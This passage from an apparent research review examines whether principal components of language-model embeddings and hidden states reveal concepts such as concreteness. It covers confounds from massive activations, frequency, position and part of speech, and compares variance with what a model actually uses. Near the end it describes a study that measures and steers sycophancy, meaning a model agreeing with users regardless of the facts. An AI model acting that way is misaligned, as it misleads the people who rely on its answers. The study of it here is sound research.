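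Psychologists long treated abstract concepts as a single category (Persichetti, Shao and colleagues, 2024, *Taxonomic structure in a set of abstract concepts*). More recent work distinguishes between kinds of abstract concept. *Abstract concepts and their varieties* describes a review by Desai and colleagues of brain-imaging studies, which compared concepts of number, emotion, morality and other people's minds. Some brain areas were active for all four, while others were active for only one.

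If language models also represent these kinds of concept in different places, the average of the abstract words may have few words near it. Suppose *limestone* is at (0, 0, 0), while words for number, emotion and morality are at (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The average abstract word is at (1, 1, 1), which is 1.7 from *limestone* but 2.4 from each of the abstract words. The line from *limestone* to this average still separates concrete from abstract perfectly, but moving *limestone* along it does not lead to any particular abstract concept. This might help explain why steering models towards figurative language worked less well than steering them towards literal language.

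For another part of their study, Hu and colleagues collected hidden states for 40 words, from *belief* to *carpet*, in 100 Wikipedia passages each, and used them to compare models. The same data could show more directly whether abstract words are less stable, that is, whether their vectors spread out more across passages than those of concrete words.

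## What besides meaning can determine the top components?

PCA ranks directions by how far the vectors spread along them, whatever causes the spread. In the middle layers of several language models, nearly all of the spread comes from a handful of very large vectors, many of them at the first token of a text. In word embeddings and unembedding matrices, the top components tend to correlate with word frequency. A token's position and a word's part of speech can also produce components. Even without any of these, whether concreteness is the first or second component can depend on which words are analyzed.

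### A mean that all the vectors share

Word vectors are rarely centred on zero. Mu and Viswanath (2017) found in *All-but-the-Top* that the average vector in several sets of English embeddings was between a sixth and a half the length of a typical word vector. This average is part of every word's vector, so it doesn't distinguish one word from another.

PCA first centres the data by subtracting the average, but singular value decomposition on its own does not. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) left the average in so that their plots would show where zero lies. Suppose *limestone* is at (10, 2) and *justice* is at (10, −2). Without centring, the squared coordinates add up to 200 horizontally and 8 vertically, so the horizontal direction accounts for 96% of the total. After centring it accounts for none, because the two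 words differ only vertically.

A difference of means avoids this problem because an average m shared by every vector cancels out: (μ₁ − m) − (μ₂ − m) = μ₁ − μ₂. The average of a single group still contains m, so *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) subtracts a general average from the group's average before using the result for steering.

The part that all states share can have a function. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a small one-layer model whose top component was the average state. When multiplied by the model's output matrix, this average gave high scores to the comma, "and", "the" and other very common tokens. Giving the model a separate place to store these default predictions shrank the average by only 6%.

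Current embedding tables have a shared mean too. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of token embeddings in six recent models. It was 0.01 to 0.13 in five models and 0.45 in the smallest, SmolLM2-135M. If all the vectors in a table were equally long, the mean's length would be the square root of the similarity times theirs, or 10% at 0.01 and 36% at 0.13, so most of these tables resemble the older embeddings.

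Shravan also reports that, excluding SmolLM2, GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model, based on mean vector lengths of 22 and 0.35. But these lengths depend on the scale of each model's vectors, and the average similarity in GPT-OSS-120B is only 0.05, so its vectors are probably just longer.

### A few enormous vectors

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes papers from 2018 and 2019 that reported that transformer vectors crowd into a narrow cone, with high cosine similarities even between unrelated words. It also describes later work, which found that some of these conclusions depended on fragile measures and that a perfectly even spread can be incompatible with useful clusters. According to *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026), anisotropy is lower in the Pythia family than in some other transformers but higher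 than in state-space models, a different kind of network.

Besides meaning, massive activations are a major influence on the top components of hidden states. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, which appear in a handful of coordinates at a single token position and are largely the same for every input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them in Qwen3-4B to one early layer. After that layer, the hidden state containing them keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle of the network.

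Later tokens attend to the tokens that have these outlier vectors. According to work summarised in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), some attention heads seem to direct their attention to such tokens when the heads have no useful information to add. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies the same outliers as the main reason hidden states in middle layers seem to collapse into a few directions.

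In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the variance this explains. They ran Wikipedia text through several models, applied PCA to the activations at a middle layer, and repeated the PCA without certain tokens. The table gives the first component's share of the variance for texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
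|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 15% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token is enough to remove the outliers in GPT-2 and Llama, but Pythia and Qwen must have outliers at other tokens, so filtering by vector length works better for them. In a related model, Qwen3-8B, removing the longest 0.8% of hidden-state vectors at an early layer cut the first component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%.

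Other studies get very different figures for similar models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations, while hundreds are needed in Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan's results for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the number depends on whether the sample includes the start of each text. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) finds a milder problem, with the largest coordinate accounting for about 9% of the variance on average. It corrects for this by capping the five most variable coordinates at three standard deviations from their means.

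Outliers are a particular risk when a researcher feeds in words one at a time. Ning and colleagues gave an early LLaMA model every token in its vocabulary as the first token of an input, and most produced very long vectors. If a list mixes one-token words with longer items such as *immigration policy*, only the one-token words have a last token that is also their first. The first component might then separate one-token words from longer items.

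A start token can keep the outlier from falling on a word. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without its usual start token, the first component still held 91% of the variance after they dropped the first token of each text. Ning and colleagues used another remedy for some of their plots, scaling every vector to length 1.

The Gemma 3 family, which CharlesL used, may have the same problem. Delisle and Tan tested ready-made sparse autoencoders on an early and a middle layer of Gemma 3 1B, excluding start and end tokens. The share of variance that the autoencoders failed to explain was about 2.1 times as large outside the first component as it was overall. If the autoencoders reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, that component holds about 52% of the variance (1 − 1/2.1).

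Changing the architecture has not removed these outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested small models with a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outliers reappeared inside it. However, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a team that avoided the usual outliers in a 1.4-billion-parameter model by replacing the standard training algorithm.

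The last layer has another kind of outlier. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found that each of eight models has between 4 and 38 coordinates that take extreme values for most inputs, not just for a few tokens. A coordinate that is always large adds more to the mean than to the variance, so centring should remove much of its effect on PCA. Such a coordinate can still distort cosine similarities between uncentred vectors. With all but its 36 outlying coordinates set to zero, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts.

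### Word frequency

With no helpful context, a model's best guess is a common token. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, show that models store this guess along one direction d of the unembedding matrix W, so that

Wd ≈ log p, up to a constant,

where p lists how often each token occurs in ordinary text. They found d by least squares in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. In every one, the tokens run from rare to common across a plot of the first two principal components.

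This is good evidence that frequency shapes the top components of unembedding matrices, although a visible gradient doesn't measure how much of the variance frequency explains. Mu and Viswanath saw the same pattern in the first two components of older word embeddings. Frequency was also the best match for Hollis and Westbury's first component.

A LessWrong post, *LLMs Universally Learn a Feature Representing Token Frequency / Rarity*, reports a frequency direction in 20 models. A token's position along this direction typically has a correlation of about 0.9 with the logarithm of its frequency. The direction combines all the principal components of the embedding matrix whose correlation with frequency passed a 5% significance test. With GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, a correlation of 0.009 passes. The post shows that frequency is easy to read from the embeddings, but not that it accounts for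 much of their variance.

Mu and Viswanath's remedy is to subtract the mean and then delete the top components, about one for every hundred dimensions. This improved word-similarity scores by roughly 2%. *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2020) notes that deletion does not always help, and that frequency is useful for distinguishing words like *the* from words with more content.

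Deleting the top components could remove the information about concreteness that a study is looking for. Mu and Viswanath deleted three components from the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, which appear to be the vectors Hollis and Westbury analysed. In Hollis and Westbury's analysis, the first three components account for 56% of the variation in concreteness (0.39² + 0.64² + 0.03²), although the two analyses used different word lists, so their components may differ.

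It is safer to compare words of similar frequency. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) divides 1,000 common words into ten frequency bands and analyses each band separately. Another option is a partial correlation, which measures how closely a component x follows concreteness y once frequency z is held fixed:

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

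Hollis and Westbury's first component correlates with concreteness at 0.39 and with frequency at 0.42. Its correlation with concreteness after controlling for frequency depends on how concreteness and frequency are related among their words. If the two are unrelated, the partial correlation is 0.43. If they correlate at 0.5 and the other two correlations are also positive, it falls to 0.23.

### Position in the text

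GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector. Ning and colleagues found that these position vectors form a helix, which remains visible when any two of the first six components of GPT-2's hidden states are plotted together. LLaMA instead encodes position by rotating vectors inside its attention heads, but its hidden states at early positions still formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later ones.

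Ning and colleagues averaged the hidden states over many texts and layers before plotting them, so position is almost the only thing that varies. The plots therefore show the shape of the position effect but not its size relative to differences in meaning.

Some of the apparent effect of position may be an effect of context. Liu and colleagues tracked how strongly each prediction relied on the frequency direction. Reliance was high at the start of a Wikipedia passage and fell as the text went on, but stayed high when they shuffled the tokens. When they spliced two passages together at token 100 or 200, reliance jumped back up at the join. A component that separates early tokens from late ones could therefore reflect how much usable context the model has.

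This matters for word lists because abstract and concrete items may differ in length, so their last tokens sit at different positions. Putting the items in one sentence frame and matching them for number of tokens avoids the problem. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) does this with pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which differ only in the last word.

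### Part of speech

Nouns have higher concreteness ratings on average (3.52) than verbs (2.92) or adjectives (2.49). Ghosh and Jiang also give the standard deviations (1.01, 0.76 and 0.51) and the numbers of words (19,056, 5,369 and 6,112). From these figures, differences between the three averages account for 18.4% of the variation in concreteness across the combined list. A component that only sorted words by part of speech could therefore correlate with concreteness at up to √0.184 = 0.43.

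Hollis and Westbury's first component, with verbs at one end and nouns at the other, correlates with concreteness at 0.39, and part of speech could explain all of that correlation. The second component's correlation of 0.64 is too high for that, since part of speech alone could produce at most 0.54 even in a list of half nouns and half adjectives. Unless their word list was unusual, the second component also reflects differences in concreteness among words of the same part of speech.

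Ghosh and Jiang avoid the problem by using only nouns, which also have the widest spread of ratings. A researcher who wants to keep the other words can subtract the average noun vector from every noun, the average verb vector from every verb, and so on. The averages for the parts of speech then no longer differ in any direction.

### How the word list decides what comes first

Suppose a sample contains two groups of words, with a share p in the first group and 1 − p in the second. Their averages are a distance d apart, and each group has a variance of w along the line that joins them. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) calls this the difference-of-means line. The overall average lies (1 − p)d from the first group's average and pd from the second's, so the distance between the groups adds

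p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

to the variance. The total along the line is w + p(1 − p)d².

If w = 1 and d = 4 for concrete and abstract words, the variance along the concreteness axis is 1 + 0.25 × 16 = 5 when half the words are concrete, and 1 + 0.0475 × 16 = 1.76 when only 5% are. If an unrelated axis at right angles, perhaps good versus bad, has a variance of 3 in both samples, concreteness is the first component in the balanced sample and the second in the other.

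The model is the same in both cases, and concreteness separates the two groups equally well. With these numbers, concreteness is the top component whenever concrete words make up between 15% and 85% of the list.

A tiny group can also produce the top component if it is far enough from the other points. With w = 1, p = 0.01 and d = 50, the variance is about 26, which is how a few first tokens can dominate. Delisle and Tan's measurements of one layer of Pythia-160M fit the formula closely. The first component held 88% of the variance in texts of 128 tokens, 67% in texts of 512 and 33% in texts of 2,049. The ratio of its variance to all the rest fell from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.49, roughly fourfold each time the texts became four times longer. The formula predicts this if each text has about the same number of outliers, because p falls fourfold when the length quadruples.

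Leaving out words from the middle of the scale, as Wartena did, has a similar effect. If ratings are spread evenly, dropping the middle third raises their variance by 44%.

Even if we use a model's whole vocabulary, the tokenizer still determines which entries it contains. Shravan found that the nearest neighbours of *run* in recent embedding tables are mostly the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or a punctuation mark. Words with many such variants count several times. Collections of sentences have their own biases too. Mu and Viswanath point out that the top direction for a set of headlines may encode what news stories have in common, and likewise for tweets.

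### Components that turn, blend and split

When two components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the sample can turn them. Suppose the true variances along two directions are 3.0 and 2.9, and a researcher draws 1,000 words from bell-shaped distributions. The true covariance between the directions is zero, but the sample's will typically be off by √(3.0 × 2.9 / 1,000) = 0.093. The first component then turns by an angle θ, where

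tan 2θ = 2 × 0.093 / (3.0 − 2.9),

so θ is about 31 degrees. With variances of 3 and 1, the same calculation gives less than 2 degrees. The two sample variances are also off by about 0.13 each, more than the gap of 0.1, so the components could easily swap places.

Resampling shows whether a component is stable. The researcher draws a new word list of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, runs PCA again, and takes the cosine similarity between the old and new first components, ignoring its sign. If the similarity stays near 1 over a few hundred repetitions, the component is stable. If individual components change direction but the first five together always predict concreteness well, the finding applies to those five dimensions together, not to any single axis.

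PCA also forces its components to be at right angles, but the directions that represent properties of words need not be. If concreteness and familiarity vary independently, each with a variance of 1, along directions 60 degrees apart, the first component lies halfway between them and correlates with each at 0.71. The second is the difference between the two. Neither component matches concreteness or familiarity, even though only those two properties vary in the vectors.

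If familiarity has a variance of 4 instead, the first component is mostly familiarity, and concreteness has a correlation of 0.29 with the first component and 0.96 with the second. Reporting only the strongest correlation would miss the smaller part of concreteness that lies in the first component. Regressing the concreteness ratings on several components at once recovers both parts, and partial correlations show whether a component still correlates with concreteness when familiarity is held fixed.

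### Names chosen after seeing the words

An analyst who tries many names for a component will probably find one that fits. With 40 words, a correlation of about 0.31 passes the usual 5% test. If the analyst tries 30 properties that are unrelated to the component and to one another, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%. With 12,000 words, chance correlations are tiny, but properties of words correlate with one another so much that several names may fit, and the best of them can still be wrong.

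The estimate is fairer if the analyst names the component using half the words and reports the correlation for the other half. Westbury and colleagues ran a stricter test by trying their measures on two other sets of embeddings.

Testing on held-out words matters even more for directions that a regression has fitted to ratings. With 768 coordinates and 1,000 words, a regression on random ratings explains about 77% of their variation in the words it was fitted to, and almost none in new ones. Liu and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect in untrained models, where larger models matched token frequencies slightly better than smaller ones because they had more coordinates to fit with.

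Shuffling the labels shows how good a match the search would find by chance. The analyst reassigns each word's full set of ratings to another word at random, so that concreteness, valence and the rest keep their correlations with one another. The analyst then repeats the search over every component and every name, and records the best match. The match found with the real ratings should be stronger than nearly all the best matches from 1,000 shuffles. Shuffling only among nouns of similar frequency is a stricter test, because the shuffled ratings keep most of their link with frequency and part of speech. If the real ratings still give a stronger match, those two properties are unlikely to explain it.

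## Do concepts lie in the directions of greatest variance?

Concepts often do not lie in the directions of greatest variance. Using the top principal components to identify a model's main axes of meaning assumes that the model relies most on whatever varies most in its vectors. Experiments on small networks show that this assumption can be badly wrong. In most of the language models tested, directions for simple word-level concepts lie away from the high-variance part of the unembedding matrix. Those tests did not include concreteness, and the result may be different for activations.

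### A small spread can decide the output

Suppose a model's final hidden states have two coordinates. The first is 10 or −10 and the second is 0.1 or −0.1, with all four combinations equally common. The variances are 100 and 0.01, so the first principal component is the first coordinate, which accounts for 99.99% of the variance.

Now suppose the model chooses between *yes*, with the unembedding vector (0, 50), and *no*, with (0, 0). *No* always scores 0. When the second coordinate is 0.1, *yes* scores 5 and has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 99.3%. When it is −0.1, *yes* scores −5 and has a probability of 0.7%. The second coordinate alone determines the answer, and its large weight makes up for its small spread.

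Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found the same thing in trained networks. They trained small networks with 32 binary inputs to report an easy property, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even for new inputs. Yet Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and almost no trace of the hard one.

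The networks did use the low-variance direction. When the researchers pushed the hidden state along the difference of means for the hard property, the network's answer about that property flipped and its other answer stayed the same. This took a much smaller push than flipping the answer about the easy property.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since properties learned first tend to get more variance. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Rarity also had an effect. A property present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them, although the networks' outputs were always correct for both. One exception was a type of image network that gave more variance to shape than to colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

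The distinction between concrete and abstract applies to nearly every word, so a language model might well learn it early. If the distinction then accounted for a large share of the variance, early learning could be part of the reason, and the share would be weak evidence of how much the model relies on it.

### Measuring use directly

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure how strongly a model's output responds to a small move in a given direction. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the token scores with respect to the hidden state, a small move v changes the scores by Jv. They define the capacity of v as

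σₚ(Jv),

the standard deviation of these changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. If every score rises by the same amount, the capacity is zero, because the probabilities do not change.

In the *yes*/*no* example, the capacity of a unit step along the second coordinate is 50√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of *yes*. This is 4.1 when p is 99.3% and 25 when p is 50%, so the same direction matters more in some contexts than others. The capacity is always zero along the first coordinate, which has nearly all the variance.

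Shafran and Geva found that the output of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters is sensitive to only about 23 to 47 effective directions, or roughly 1% of the dimensions. These directions change with the context. For 50 concepts, difference-of-means directions had 90.4% more capacity than random directions of the same length, and probe directions had 37.6% more.

Besides capacity, successful steering needs a push that favours the concept's tokens over others, and those tokens must already be fairly likely. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the top 2.5%. If figurative wordings were unlikely to begin with, this may help explain why steering turned so few literal sentences into figurative ones.

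### How much of a concept lies in the tail?

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, compared concept directions with the high-variance directions of the unembedding matrix. The comparison grew out of an attempt to carry concept directions from one language to another using axes taken from that matrix. Random axes worked just as well for this.

The tests covered 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and 27 concepts, each defined by 4 to 228 word pairs. Ten concepts are verb forms, six are other grammatical contrasts, seven are semantic (such as male–female and country–capital), and four are pairs of languages. For each concept, the words were fed in one at a time, and the difference of means v was taken from the final layer.

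The axes come from the matrix

Σ = average of γ(w)γ(w)ᵀ over tokens w, plus a small constant on the diagonal,

where γ(w) is the unembedding vector of w. Its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … run from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The spectral energy of v on axis i is

Eᵢ = (v · uᵢ)² / ‖v‖²,

which is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along that axis. The energies add up to 1.

Acharya and colleagues summarize each direction with one number, the Gini deviation. They go through the axes in order of decreasing variance and plot the direction's cumulative energy against the cumulative variance. The Gini deviation is the area between this curve and the diagonal. It is negative if the energy accumulates more slowly than the variance, which means that the direction lies mostly in the low-variance tail.

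Suppose there are two axes with eigenvalues 4 and 1, so the first has 80% of the variance. For the direction (1, 2), the curve goes from (0, 0) through (0.8, 0.2) to (1, 1). The area under the curve is 0.2 and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the Gini deviation is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

| Direction | Energy on first axis | Energy on second axis | Gini deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 20% | 80% | −0.30 |
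| Random, on average | 50% | 50% | −0.15 |
| (2, 1) | 80% | 20% | 0 |

A random direction also has a negative score, because it spreads its energy evenly over axes with unequal variance. So a negative score alone does not show that a concept has less of its energy on the top axes than a random direction does.

The Gini deviation was negative in all 17 models, with a mean of −0.282. Acharya and colleagues compare concept directions with random ones in nine Qwen models. The deviation there averages −0.31 for concept directions and −0.18 for random ones, so more than half of the effect would appear in any direction.

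The second measure, which includes a random baseline for every model, counts axes from highest variance to lowest until they hold half of a direction's energy, then takes the share of total variance those axes cover. The average is 0.926 for concepts and 0.758 for random directions. Concepts lie clearly further into the low-variance tail in 14 of the 17 models. The two figures are nearly equal in Llama-3.2-3B (0.771). Concepts are slightly closer to the high-variance axes than random directions in Llama-3.2-1B (0.738 against 0.748) and much closer in OLMoE-1B-7B (0.620 against 0.736).

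Subtraction could produce this pattern artificially, since it cancels whatever the two words in a pair have in common. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two methods that do not subtract. Sparse autoencoder features gave Gini deviations of −0.19 to −0.28 in three models. Linear probes gave −0.167 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B. Random directions in Qwen2.5-3B score −0.175, nearly the same as the probes there, so the autoencoder features support the finding better than the probes do.

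Contrasts between unembedding vectors behave differently. Subtracting the unembedding vectors of the paired words gave positive Gini deviations in all four models tested, from +0.05 to +0.10, while random pairs of tokens scored −0.07 to −0.12. The same concept can therefore stand out among a model's output vectors even if its direction computed from the hidden states lies in the tail.

On these axes, variance measures how much a step changes the token scores. If we ignore the model's final normalisation, moving a final hidden state by v changes the score of token w by γ(w) · v. The average square of this change is vᵀΣv, leaving out the small constant. In the two-axis example, this is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 for a step of length 1 along (1, 2), and 2.5 for an average random step. A step along a tail direction therefore changes the token scores less than an average random step of the same length.

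This seems to conflict with Shafran and Geva's finding that concept directions affect the output more than random ones do. However, their measure gives likely tokens more weight, while Σ counts every token equally. Their measure also includes the effect on later tokens and the processing in the remaining layers. A direction could change the scores of few tokens but still change the ones that matter in a particular context.

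### Does grammar take up the high-variance part?

Acharya and colleagues suggest that grammar occupies the high-variance axes and concepts the lower-variance ones. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify the part of speech of 6,585 words in English sentences, using only the hidden state's position on the top 10% or the bottom 10% of the axes by variance. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

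| Model | Top 10% of axes | Bottom 10% | Random subspace of the same size | All dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.4 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.8 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1 | 62.5 | 60.2 | 83.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.4 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 85.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 56.0 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.2 | 55.5 | 56.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.7 | 57.6 | 55.5 | 78.7 |
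| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2 | 58.6 | 57.5 | 81.3 |

The top axes did better in six of the eight models and worse in the two Qwen 2.5 models. This pattern held when the researchers used 5% or 20% of the axes instead. With Chinese text, the bottom axes did better in both models they tried, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B.

The top axes have 26% to 40% of the variance and the bottom axes less than 3%, but their accuracies differ by at most about five points. Part of speech seems to be spread over the whole space, though slightly more concentrated in the top axes in most models.

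Variance also separates grammar from meaning poorly among the 27 concepts. Sixteen of them are grammatical, and the verb forms lie about as far into the tail as the semantic contrasts do. A word's part of speech may lie nearer the top and its inflection in the tail, but the tests do not separate the two.

In a steering experiment, Acharya and colleagues split each concept direction into the parts that lie along the top 10%, the middle and the bottom 10% of the axes. They added each part to the hidden states at four layers and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In Gemma-2-2B, at a strength of 20, the top part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the bottom part by 1.8%. In Llama-3.2-3B, at a strength of 1, the figures were 4.6% and 2.9%. In Llama-3.1-8B they were 383% and 223%, so both parts had badly damaged the model's predictions. The difference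 was not significant in Mistral-7B, and in Qwen2.5-3B the bottom part did more damage at the higher strength. The researchers chose which strengths to highlight after seeing all the results.

They interpret the extra damage as interference with grammar. A simpler explanation is that a push along the top axes changes the token scores more, so it would disturb predictions even if those axes had nothing to do with grammar. Adding random vectors from the top and bottom axes would help distinguish the two explanations.

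### What would the test show for concreteness?

The result does not show whether concreteness is a top principal component, because the axes come from the unembedding matrix rather than from a PCA of activations. A direction can rank low in one and high in the other.

Small samples can also make concept directions noisy. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed difference-of-means vectors for 1,036 concepts, such as honesty against deception, from pairs of contrasting stories. With eight stories on each side, the vectors sorted new stories well (median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model), but two vectors for the same concept from different stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. If each vector is the true direction plus independent noise, more than half of its squared length is noise. Some of the 27 concepts rest on as few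 as four word pairs, so their spectral energy may partly describe noise. Concreteness has thousands of rated nouns, which would make its direction much more stable.

A small addition to the earlier proposed PCA experiment on a broad word list would test this for the concept of concreteness. A researcher would compute the difference between the mean vectors of concrete and abstract nouns of similar frequency, measure its spectral energy on the principal components at each layer, and repeat both steps many times with shuffled labels.

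Shuffled labels are a better baseline than random directions. The difference between two random groups of words comes from variation among the words, so on average its energy on each component is proportional to that component's variance. The curve for this difference therefore follows the diagonal, with a Gini deviation near 0, while a random direction would score below 0. A researcher who used only random directions as a baseline could mistake a score near 0 for a sign that concreteness favours the top components.

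If most of the concreteness direction's energy lay on the first few principal components, concreteness would be dominant in terms of variance, as it nearly is in word2vec. If the energy lay on the low-variance components, PCA plots would not show the distinction, even though probes find it easily. Measuring the energy on the unembedding axes would also show how strongly a step along the direction changes the token scores. Neither measurement would show whether the model relies on concreteness more than on other properties.

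### When does PCA help in practice?

In AxBench, the comparison of steering methods described earlier, Wu and colleagues ran PCA for each concept on 72 texts that all contained it and used the first component. These components detected concepts far less well than difference of means and steered less than half as strongly. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, PCA's detection AUROC was 0.559, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

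PCA can miss a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge when every text mentions it, because centring the data subtracts much of what the texts share. The first component then describes how the texts differ, perhaps in topic or format. Including texts without the bridge made no significant difference, presumably because the texts also differ in many larger ways. The arbitrary sign of a component may also lower the average AUROC, since a component that separates the texts perfectly but points the wrong way has an AUROC of 0.

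Difference of means can steer much better than it did in AxBench, where it scored 0.239 out of 2. Scherbakov and colleagues, who also combined ratings of concept, relevance and fluency, report average scores of 1.18 to 1.27. Their task was easier because each prompt was already about the concept's theme, while the concepts in AxBench often had nothing to do with the prompt.

PCA can be more useful when researchers keep many components. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, used it to control sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. They wrote 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts, each pair ending in the same answer letter. In one prompt that letter stood for the option the user preferred, and in the other for the option the model had chosen when the prompt included no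 user opinion. They ran PCA on the differences between the paired hidden states and kept the first 100 or 150 components, depending on the model.

While the model writes, their method multiplies the part of the hidden state within these components by β² and the rest by β. Honesty rose fairly steadily as they raised β in the three models they tested, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. The four other methods they tried had correlations between −0.29 and 0.46. But their own method's correlation fell to 0.09 when they used a different number of components.

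The components don't cleanly represent sycophancy. Chen and colleagues multiplied the first ten by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens they correspond to. One end had words such as *reasoning* and *rationale*. The other mixed words of agreement, such as *indeed* and *truly*, with unrelated programming terms such as *MockMvc*. They had also subtracted the average difference between sycophantic and honest prompts, which is the difference of means, before running PCA. The components therefore describe how the pairs vary around that contrast, not the contrast itself. Comparing them with a random subspace of the same size would show how much the choice of components matters.

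PCA is better at finding concepts when other sources of variation are held fixed. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, had a model answer the same prompt 30 times, averaged the hidden states over each answer, and ran PCA on the 30 averages. Because the prompt never changed, style could account for much of the remaining variation. They then steered the model in both directions along each of the first two components and had another language model name the main difference between the resulting texts in one word.

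This is a better way to name a component than looking at the words at its ends, because the name describes what the direction does to the output. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the names matched a style control, such as formality or sarcasm, that people had asked for without seeing the results. With PCA on embeddings of the answers' text instead of the model's hidden states, 38.4% matched. People judged the steered texts to fit the names in 75.6% of ratings. Random directions would be a useful baseline here too, since a judge who has to name the main difference between two texts will always give an answer.

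The method failed on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where only 35.3% of the names matched. The model's first two components mostly reflected the format of the answers, and Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that style may lie in later components they did not examine. In preliminary tests, they found that directions from labelled examples steered more strongly than the method's directions, even where the method worked.
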